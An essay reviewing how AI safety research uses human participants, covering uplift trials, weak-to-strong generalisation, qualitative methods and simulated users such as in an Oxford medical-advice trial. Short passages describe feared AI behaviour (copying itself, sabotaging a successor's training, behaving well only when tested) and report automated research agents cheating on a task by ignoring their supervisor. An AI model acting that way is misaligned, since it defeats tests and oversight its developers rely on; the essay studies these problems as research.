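In the summer of 2025, a trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks in molecular biology, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. In a post published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the organisers wrote that the trial had taken four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. An AI company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

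The argument that human studies are too slow has three premises. Companies decide on releases within weeks, a careful trial takes months, and a result about one model is little evidence about the next. If all three hold, a trial cannot inform the release of the model it tested or of any later one. The first two are well supported, but they do not establish the third, which the argument also needs. Four new models could appear during a trial without changing what novices can do in a laboratory.

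The organiser drew a milder conclusion, proposing that companies continue to score every new model on benchmarks while researchers run in-depth trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean in practice. Adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. The plan suits only releases that a company can reverse. If a trial reveals a problem, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

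*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects other remedies from people who had run uplift studies. One is to freeze a version of the model for the length of the study, which prevents updates halfway through but leaves the model increasingly out of date. Another is a phased rollout, in which some users get a new system before others, so the comparison takes place during the release. Researchers who study anti-poverty programmes are having the same dispute. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* describes growing concern that randomised trials are too slow for AI, and recommends adapting them rather than giving them up.

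Research can be slow even when it leaves people out. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured how old language models were when an evaluation of them was submitted to a journal or posted as a preprint. The median age was 314.5 days when people assessed the model and 261 days when software did. After adjustment, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.448). The comparison is weak because the study could classify only 278 of 688 evaluations, with just 60 in the human group, and because assessing a model's answers is quicker than running a trial with users. Still, the typical automated evaluation was of a model more than eight months old, although a company can test its own model without submitting the results to a journal.

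Automated tests can also be expensive. According to the METR post, one leading biology benchmark cost $2.9 million, $1 million more than the trial, and models beat most such benchmarks within months.

### The most dangerous systems do not exist yet

Even an instant trial could study only people who use today's systems. If the gravest risks come from far more capable systems, and if a system's effects on people depend on what it can do, then no sample of current users, however large, includes the people researchers need to study.

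Researchers who work on oversight accept much of this argument. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) acknowledges that current systems differ in many important ways from the future ones that matter most, so oversight techniques are often unnecessary and cumbersome today. It still recommends experiments with people, using a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, and researchers compare the results with what an expert would have accepted. Although the design cannot reproduce a future system, it puts participants in the position of supervising a machine that knows more than they do.

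The objection also applies to most of the alternatives, since nobody can benchmark a model that doesn't exist yet or inspect its internal workings. A sceptic who favours tests of today's models over tests of today's people has to show that models' behaviour will carry over to the future better than people's will. That is far from obvious, because most of the people who will supervise AI systems in 2030 are already adults, while the systems will have been replaced several times by then.

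### Dangers that do not depend on a user

Some feared harms don't depend on a user's decisions. An AI system might copy itself to another computer, sabotage the training of its successor, or behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. If the danger comes from what the AI does unprompted, researchers should study the AI itself, because interviewing its users won't reveal what it does when nobody is watching.

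*Testbed evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers have found many safety failures only after releasing a model, and that this will become unacceptable once systems are capable enough. Developers would then have to look for failures in test environments where the AI cannot do anything truly dangerous. An essay on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic proposes "putting up bumpers", named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. This strategy would combine many largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model early, including audits of its internal workings, red-teaming and monitoring after release, none of which requires a study of the model's users.

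This argument is right within its limits, but it does not apply to misuse, where the danger depends on what a person manages to do with the system's help, or to emotional dependence, where the harm is a change in the person. These two problems make up a large part of what safety researchers worry about.

Even when an AI is misaligned, human behaviour still matters once someone has to respond. An audit that detects sabotage protects nobody if the engineer on duty has seen nine false alarms that week and dismisses this one too. *Testbed evals* itself warns that an AI's behaviour could look good to people without being good. That risk depends partly on what people can detect, which researchers can measure by planting flaws in an AI's plans and counting how many the reviewers find.

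### Waiting for proof of harm

The argument from delay is that if governments must wait for measured harm to people before they act, they may not get convincing evidence until a disaster happens. A technology can work without trouble for years and then fail catastrophically. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this case in detail. It adds that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of the research comes from firms that regulation would affect. Demands for more evidence also have a bad history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action" against tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 2024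 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science.

Casper and colleagues support gathering evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Poor understanding of a risk may justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label supplies missing information. They list 15 process regulations, such as registering powerful models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. When they wrote, the United States had only one of them, a government AI institute. Paskov and colleagues note that California and New York now have laws requiring public reports of safety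 evaluations.

The other side disagrees less than it seems to. Casper and colleagues quote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers that asks for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, and requiring a registration form hardly counts as one. Some opponents fear that process rules will burden companies and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules will lead to stricter ones only if the information persuades policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

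This argument concerns the burden of proof and leaves the choice of research method open. A government can require incident reports this year and fund a trial next year. The METR post likewise urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The complaint that researchers study whatever is easy to measure applies at least as strongly to benchmarks. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many harmlessness benchmarks mainly reflected a model's general capabilities.

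The sceptics have a point about studies that find no harm. A company that wants to delay regulation could claim its system is safe by citing a trial that was too small to detect the harm.

### Replacing the person with a model

Researchers who need faster results often use an AI model in place of the human. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a much larger one for the future AI. They listed as one advantage that the setup "does not require working with humans, so feedback loops are fast".

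They first trained the small model on the correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

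where "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the flawed labels and "ceiling" is its accuracy with perfect ones. If a supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely copied its supervisor would score 0.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers where they contradicted the labels. But the students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real training from human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that current methods of training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

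The design can be used before any superhuman system exists because it relies on the gap in ability between the two models. Its drawback is that the supervisor makes a small model's mistakes instead of a person's. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisor's errors less often, but warned that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which may make human errors much easier for them to copy. As one check, they suggested having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

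Later theory has made the supervisor's errors look more important. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the training objective and to the weak supervisor, which must be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. How well calibrated human supervisors are on a given task is a question about people. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) adds that the stronger model can surpass its supervisor only after enough pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

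In 2026 Anthropic had Claude do the research as well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning earlier methods on a small pair of models, and they reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 for about $18,000 within five days, less time than most user studies need to recruit participants.

Not all of the gains carried over to other tasks and settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one ignored the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer was usually correct. The researchers disqualified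 the entry, but they now think that designing good tests is becoming the bottleneck. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, describes its tests as only proxies for misalignment in real use.

Research on debate has also substituted models for human judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges to save money and time, and ran about five million model calls. They suspected that training had prepared the judges to answer questions rather than weigh arguments, and called for comparisons with human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still uses model judges. It cites earlier evidence that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but tend to favour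 longer answers and their own.

### Two predictions

If the sceptics are right, repeating a human study with next year's model should give a different result. Tests without people should also work nearly as well, leading to the same decisions about which models to release and which oversight methods to use.

The two predictions are in tension. A benchmark can replace a study of users only if its scores track what happens to users, and establishing that requires a study of users. If human results go out of date within months, the link between benchmark and user may too, and researchers would have to recruit participants again to find out. Tests of what an AI does unprompted largely avoid this problem, because they were never substitutes for a study of users.

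## The case for interviews and participation over experiments

Some researchers share the sceptics' doubts about trials but want more research with people, through interviews, fieldwork and participatory design. They think AI safety took its idea of good evidence from computer science, and so favours experiments even where another method would suit the question better.

An early statement of this view appeared in 2019, the year Irving and Askell called for social scientists to run experiments. In *AI's social sciences deficit*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sloane and Moss urged AI engineers to draw on a broad range of social sciences, including those that use qualitative methods. They thought it misguided to frame social problems only in quantitative terms and study them in abstract laboratory situations, because AI "does not fail people in a lab; it fails them in real life".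 Their argument is stronger if it means that researchers in a laboratory tend to find only the failures they set out to look for, since the quoted objection, taken literally, would also count against drug trials.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued more broadly that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about safety, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. They wrote as Britain was putting £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI and companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. At a Stanford workshop later that year, summarised by Valenzuela and Harding (2024) in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Lazar said a sociotechnical approach meant combining deep technical work with an equally serious study of how technology interacts with incentives and power. The British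 taskforce had other priorities. According to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, it used its first progress report to announce advisers from AI research and national security, and said it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed".

Lazar and Nelson's argument is more about who sets the research agenda than about how to collect data. A sociotechnical programme can include many experiments, as Weidinger and colleagues' does. Some critics object to broadening the field at all. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* warned that lumping different issues together would expose them to toxic political debate. Nelson replied that the term had always covered a mixture of issues, and that others were trying to narrow it.

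Bo and colleagues criticise trials more directly, arguing that uplift studies largely reproduce the preference in machine learning for controlled conditions, average effects and numerical outcomes. They call this outlook positivist, after the philosophical position that there is one objective reality, which researchers uncover through scientific inquiry. They add that people who run uplift studies worry about unrealistic tasks but rarely consult the human-computer interaction research on this problem.

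That criticism is only partly fair. A government that wants to know how much a chatbot helps novices needs a controlled trial that measures the average effect, so the case for interviews and participation has to rest on other questions.

### When nobody has defined the harm

Before an experiment starts, researchers have to decide what to measure, and good practice is to commit to that choice so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. But if they don't yet know what the harm consists of, choosing a measure means answering that question before collecting any data.

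A trial of software that schedules home-care visits might measure how many visits start on time and find an improvement. Interviews with the workers might reveal that the tighter schedule had removed a few minutes of conversation in which they used to notice that a client had stopped eating. The trial would have missed this because its designers did not know that the conversation served a medical purpose.

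Measuring every possible outcome would produce more false alarms. If a trial tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Statistical corrections reduce that risk but make real effects harder to detect. So researchers need some way to choose which outcomes to measure, and asking the people involved is an easy one. One technical researcher in industry told Bo and colleagues that people in the field tend to make up a scale from 0 to 100 and treat it as the measure of goodness, although it is "literally a number we decided".

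A missing outcome does more damage once developers train a system to improve the measure. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT discussed a result that he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Under mild assumptions, a system that optimises only some of the things a person values will eventually make that person's situation arbitrarily bad. Suppose a home-care visit lasts 30 minutes, with *a* minutes for scheduled tasks and *b* for conversation, and that its value is

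value = ln(a) + ln(b), where a + b = 30

An equal split gives a value of 5.4. Software that counts only the scheduled tasks will keep cutting the conversation. The value falls to 3.4 when one minute of conversation is left and to −0.7 when one second is left, and it has no lower limit.

Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same mathematics applies if the two things matter to different people. Those whose concerns are missing from the measure end up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits. Valenzuela and Harding report that some of the audience doubted how well this describes real systems, since the conclusion may not follow if the things people value are connected. For example, doing the scheduled tasks well might require some conversation. The result is a good reason to find out what a measure omits, but it doesn't establish that interviews are the best way to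 do so.

### What an average conceals

An average can also hide effects on individuals. Suppose access to a chatbot raises half the participants' scores by 20 points and lowers the other half's by 20. The average effect is zero, although the chatbot affected everyone. Researchers can compare the two groups if they recorded what distinguishes them, such as experience. If the difference is something they didn't think to record, such as whether people checked the chatbot's first answer, they may discover it only by watching a dozen people work.

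A sociotechnical researcher told Bo and colleagues that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if you ask the right questions and work carefully. A governance researcher wanted qualitative studies of how people use AI's output in complex strategic tasks, which may have no sensible score to average. Another interviewee complained that red-teaming reports often don't explain successful attacks in enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. Developers can't work out what to fix from the attack success rate alone.

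How much ten people can reveal depends on how common the problem is. If it affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees has experienced it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If researchers interview ten randomly chosen users, the chance that at least one has experienced a given problem is 89% if it affects one user in five, 40% if it affects one in twenty and 1% if it affects one in a thousand. A few interviews are therefore a good way to discover common problems, but they are likely to miss rare disasters unless researchers already know whom to look for.

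### Situated knowledge

Supporters of participation also argue that people who live with a system know things about it that outsiders do not. They often draw on the concept of situated knowledge, from feminist philosophy of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) rejected the idea that scientists can see everything from nowhere in particular, which she called "the god trick". She argued that everyone observes from some position and with some instruments, and that objectivity means being answerable for that position. She also saw good reason to expect people with little power to see more clearly, because they are less likely to believe that the powerful see everything.

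Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, note that platforms often wrongly flag health information for transgender people as misinformation. If outsiders who label posts for a benchmark make the same mistake, a moderation system will score well for removing accurate advice. Ajmani and colleagues also discuss hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience. The concept of sexual assault, for instance, gave survivors a way to describe what had happened to them. A questionnaire may miss an experience for which the researchers have no word, so Ajmani and colleagues want studies to start from the participants' own terms.

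Participants can still be wrong. A care worker may be right that the conversations mattered but wrong about why the schedule changed. Haraway warned against romanticising the views of less powerful people, whose standpoints are not "innocent" and need the same critical examination as anyone else's. She equally opposed relativism, the position that every perspective is as good as any other.

### Combining different ideas of knowledge

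Few supporters of qualitative research want to abolish experiments. Bo and colleagues recommend epistemological pluralism, the view that methods based on different ideas of knowledge can complement one another. *Epistemological Pluralism* (Miller, Baird and colleagues, 2008) developed this approach for research on environmental problems and describes three ideas of knowledge. On the mechanistic view, knowledge is objective, replicable and useful for prediction. On the contingent view, causes depend on context and on how people behave. On the narrative view, knowledge is interpretation and reflects people's values. A trial fits most easily with the mechanistic view, and a long interview about someone's life with the narrative one.

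Under pluralism in this sense, an interviewer would help choose a trial's question and the outcome it measures, so adding a few interviews to a trial would not count. Miller and colleagues complain that in most interdisciplinary research one discipline sets the question and the others provide a service, an arrangement they call "epistemological sovereignty". Their example is an ecologist who designs a project and only later invites a social scientist. A team that designs an uplift trial and then hires an interviewer to collect quotations is doing much the same.

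Persson, Hornborg and colleagues (2018), in *Toward an alternative dialogue between the social and natural sciences*, warn that these sciences often make incompatible assumptions about what exists, and that researchers underestimate the problem. Suppose a trial uses a questionnaire and finds that an AI companion has no effect on its users' autonomy, while in an interview study most users say they no longer make decisions without it. At least one of the studies is wrong if autonomy is a fixed quantity, but they may be about different things if people partly define autonomy for themselves. Pluralism offers no rule for deciding between these readings. Many projects don't need one, because researchers who discover a harm through interviews and then count it in a trial can treat it as the same harm throughout.

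Human-computer interaction has been through a similar dispute. The field grew out of computer science and engineering, and early researchers treated the human as a user who processes information on a screen, which suited laboratory tests. *What is (H)CI* (Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changed. Personal computers reached people who were free not to use them, and technology later spread into the rest of life, so researchers had to understand what people cared about. Some failures also showed the need for this. When the military rejected speech recognition, which had looked like an easier way to control a computer, researchers realised that they needed to understand the users and the culture of their organisation.

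According to Bo and colleagues, qualitative methods needed deliberate advocacy to gain acceptance, and researchers in the field still often sideline or misinterpret them. Researchers never stopped running experiments, and they now use several approaches side by side. The change may be harder to make in AI safety, because people soon stop using a bad interface if they have a choice, whereas a dangerous AI system could be very popular.

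Bo and colleagues cite explainable AI as another warning. Its developers assumed that explanations would help people work with AI, until studies found that explanations can increase over-reliance and make decisions worse. However, some of that evidence came from controlled experiments, so it is a reason to study people but not a reason to prefer interviews over experiments.

### Two reasons to let people take part

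Supporters of participation often treat two separate reasons for it as one. One is that participants know things that researchers need to know. The other is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them.

At the Stanford workshop, researchers from Google DeepMind presented a project in which focus groups discussed how a language model should behave. Valenzuela and Harding report that the audience questioned whether the project could make the rules democratically legitimate, since a leading AI company had run it and the company's researchers had written the rules. The speakers acknowledged the concern but emphasised the situated knowledge that advocacy groups can contribute. That knowledge is a good reason to invite such groups, but it does not make the rules democratically legitimate.

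Either reason can hold without the other. A convicted fraudster may know better than anyone how criminals would misuse a voice-cloning program, but that doesn't entitle him to a vote on its design. The residents of a town where the police plan to install facial recognition can have a right to refuse it even if they know nothing about the system that its developers don't. Democracies likewise let people vote without testing their knowledge of monetary policy. Participants at the workshop suggested that developers might have to consult communities that don't yet have access to a technology, and so can't have learned anything from living with it.

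The two reasons also require different evidence. If the purpose is knowledge, researchers can check whether participants raised problems that a cheaper method had missed, and a few well-informed people may be enough. To judge whether people had a real say, researchers need to know whom the participants represented and whether their views changed anything. A fair vote can give people a say without teaching researchers anything. A company can also learn a lot from a workshop and then ignore what the participants wanted, which is one form of what critics call participation-washing.

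A right to a say can hinder research. Ajmani and colleagues want people to govern how others know them, though they don't recommend this approach for every project. If governing included a veto over findings, a community could block a report that it was mistaken about a system. Only the claim about knowledge bears on epistemic fit, because the right to a say doesn't depend on whether interviews are informative.

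### What interviews miss

A few interviews cannot show how common a harm is, even if no one interviewed reports it. If none of ten randomly chosen users has experienced the harm, it could still affect about a quarter of all users, at the usual 95% confidence level.

AI interviewers may make larger samples practical. According to the newsletter benn, Anthropic completed 81,000 interviews across 159 countries in three months with a team of 25. An earlier World Bank study took two years and almost 400 people to complete 60,000 interviews in 23 countries. Cotter, De and Kumar, in *AI interviewers can't connect with people the way human researchers can*, object that such interviewers produce data but no meaning. The World Bank's researchers in Uzbekistan did write that they felt a sympathy for the people they met that they had not felt in any earlier study. That sympathy may have made them better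 listeners, but it doesn't make their findings correct. A more basic problem is that people who will confide in a chatbot may differ from people who won't, and a larger sample doesn't remove that difference.

Interpretations are also hard to check. Two researchers may read the same transcript differently, and readers usually see only the quotations the researchers selected. One safeguard is to have several people classify the material independently, as Bo and colleagues did with their interviews, but agreement can be misleading. Two people who each label 90% of remarks "harmless" at random will agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), and people with the same training may make the same mistake. A better check is to derive a prediction from the interviews and test it on new participants, which often means running an experiment.

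The hardest problem with relying on people's own accounts for AI safety research is that they cannot report effects they don't notice. Haraway herself wrote that "we are not immediately present to ourselves". Someone whose opinions have shifted over months of conversation may sincerely say that the chatbot had no influence. A programmer may feel as skilled as ever until the coding assistant stops working. To detect this loss of skill, Bo and colleagues proposed in their survey testing employees' programming over time, which does not depend on whether the employees have noticed a decline.

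Fieldwork helps a little, because an observer can see habits that people don't mention. Data & Society's *AI on the Ground* makes the stronger claim that researchers can fully understand AI's impact only by observing, listening to and speaking with people on the ground. But a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system may never learn that software made the decision, so she could not tell an interviewer about it. Comparing the system's decisions on thousands of applicants might reveal the bias.

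## Whether benchmarks and simulated users can replace real users

Checking a hiring system for bias may not require any participants. The three views first differ on whether researchers can also test a system that people talk to without participants. The most direct evidence comes from a trial of chatbots as medical advisers.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to decide what to do as if they were the patient. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and three doctors had revised them until they agreed on the right response to each. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly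 assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3% when they received the full scenarios directly, without a user. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a success rate of a little under half. A developer who had tested only the models would have expected them to help users.

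The fall from 94.9% to about a third probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched a list drawn up by four other doctors, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model may well have named more. The choice of response allowed only one answer, and the average gap on it was still at least 12 points, although the gap for Llama 3 could have been due to chance. That choice also matters more for safety, because a patient who calls an ambulance in time doesn't need to know the diagnosis.

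Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score when given the full scenario, so participants had often given them too little information or the models had misinterpreted it. Participants' final answers then included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely able to pick out the correct suggestions.

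Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Two users described symptoms of the bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and a usable description of the case. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. When a scenario is pasted into a prompt, most of the history-taking has already been done, which helps explain why the models did so well alone. A possible remedy is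 to make models ask the key questions before they give advice.

The trial has limits too. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that participants acted out scripted illnesses, and that the researchers used the models through a programming interface instead of a finished product such as ChatGPT. Real patients feel their symptoms rather than read about them, which could make the symptoms easier or harder to describe. The models also date from 2024. These limits don't justify testing a model alone, since the same models gave very different results on the same scenarios once people were involved.

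### What the cheaper tests would have predicted

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a developer could have detected the problem with two tests that don't need real users. The first was MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with that of its users. The model scored higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases it scored above 80% while users scored below 20%. The two scores were also largely uncorrelated, so the benchmark gave little indication of where users would do best.

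The second test replaced every participant with a simulated user, an AI model prompted to play a person. GPT-4o was given a scenario and told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. It consulted the same three models in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right response 57.3% of the time, much better than people did. Their choices were also far too uniform, since for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

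The simulation also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two or three points higher at choosing a response, whereas a perfect simulation would have matched the full ten-point difference. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and human scores. The trial used only ten scenarios, one simulator and one prompt, so it can't settle how useful simulation is in general, but the prompt followed the best published method at the time.

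Tests without people can also make a model look worse than it is. The doctors' magazine Pulse reported on an American study that tested ChatGPT Health on scripted cases. In 52% of the emergencies, the system advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to hospital at once. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with five other models. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% when they received messages written as a patient might write them and could answer freely instead of picking a letter. Neither study involved patients, so neither can show which format comes closer to what happens to them.

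The problem extends beyond medicine. Paskov and colleagues cite research showing that benchmarks alone predict real effects poorly, especially on economically or strategically important tasks. Biology benchmarks are similarly poor predictors of real effects on laboratory work.

### How simulated users work and why researchers want them

Most simulated users are models prompted with a role, a goal, some facts and rules about how to behave. The simulated user and the system under test exchange messages until the task ends, and then software or another model scores the result. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark for customer-service agents, the simulated customer's goal is to return an order or change a flight. After the conversation, the benchmark compares the company's database with the correct final state.

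More elaborate simulated users include "digital twins", which are models prompted with a particular person's answers to earlier surveys, and models trained on real people's messages to write more like them. Developers use simulated users for training as well as testing. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes errors by simulated users that the final score can hide. For example, a simulated customer may volunteer a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent passes a task that was meant to test whether it would ask.

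*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, including three commercial products. Fourteen cited speed and scale as reasons, eight cited cost, eight cited the hope of including a wider range of people, and six cited sparing participants from harm. One of those six gave the example of experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal, which nobody could ethically run on people in danger.

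Simulation is cheap. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) reports a cost of $60.49 for 5,700 simulated survey responses, or about one cent each. But payments to participants are not always the main expense of a human study. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, or about £2,900 for the whole sample. Simulation mostly saves the time spent on ethics approval, recruitment, pilot studies and replacing participants, such as the 98 people in their study whose chatbot stopped responding.

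### Objections that better models would not answer

Agnew and colleagues divide their objections into practical obstacles and intrinsic conflicts. The practical obstacles are that models produce fabricated information, reflect the attitudes of the period their training data comes from, represent minority opinions badly, and have no reaction times or facial expressions to measure. They accept that technical progress may solve all of these.

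Agnew and colleagues don't think simulating participants can be reconciled with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. People who take part in developing a system can object, withdraw their data or go to a journalist, and a simulation can't do these things for them. Agnew and colleagues argue that it is particularly odd to remedy the exclusion of marginalised groups by simulating them. This is a strong argument about who gets a say, but not about whether simulations are accurate, because it would hold even if they predicted every answer correctly.

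The argument from understanding is about what researchers can know. When a participant rates a website two out of seven, researchers know what the answer means because they can imagine being in that person's place. If an alien wandered into the laboratory and nudged the computer mouse so that it registered a two, researchers would have no grounds for calling that a preference. Agnew and colleagues think the possibility of "trading places" with a language model is also very limited, and that its fluent English makes this easy to forget.

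This limits what researchers can conclude from a simulation alone, but they can still use one as an instrument. A toxicologist can learn from rats without knowing what it is like to be a rat, as long as rats and people have reacted alike to similar poisons. But toxicologists also know a good deal about why the two react alike, which helps them judge a new poison. Nobody knows nearly as much about why a model's replies resemble a patient's, so researchers who rely on the resemblance have to keep checking it.

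### How closely simulated users match people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check so far of simulated users in customer service. It compared 451 people with 31 simulators, playing the customer for the same agent in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". Simulated customers supplied details in advance, stayed polite and rarely complained. They also wrote fewer short messages, which made up 29% of people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's.

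Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. When they rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. They also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, and measured the average gap between human and simulated success rates across six levels of difficulty:

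gap = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of human attempts at level i. For American participants the gap was 15.1 points. On the tasks the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time.

Some of that difference is probably noise, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. An agent that passes a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵). This noise can't explain the difference between groups of people, because every group was compared with the same simulated scores. The gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, so a company that relied on the simulation would have misjudged the agent's performance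 most for the customers it served worst.

Other comparisons are more favourable. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites SimulatorArena, an earlier project in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as human judges did on two tasks, maths tutoring and writing documents. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which, and had GPT-4o play each of them in a parallel experiment. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but a person's own earlier choices predicted their preferences far better than the simulation did. The simulated users also raised different topics from the real ones and were more easily swayed by the order of the options.

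*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports that rehearsed conversations between two people's AI twins helped predict how much the people would like each other, beyond what questionnaires and past ratings could show. But the twins' judgements did not match their owners', and making the twins sound more like their owners made them less accurate.

Simulated users seem least useful for estimating the size of an effect, which safety researchers often need to know. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared them with people in an experiment where participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. When the AI sounded confident about college mathematics, 90.1% of people relied on it. One model simulating users did so 5.2% of the time and another 94.8%. The second model was close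 to the human rate for confident answers, but it also relied on 83.3% of hesitant ones, compared with 14.6% for people.

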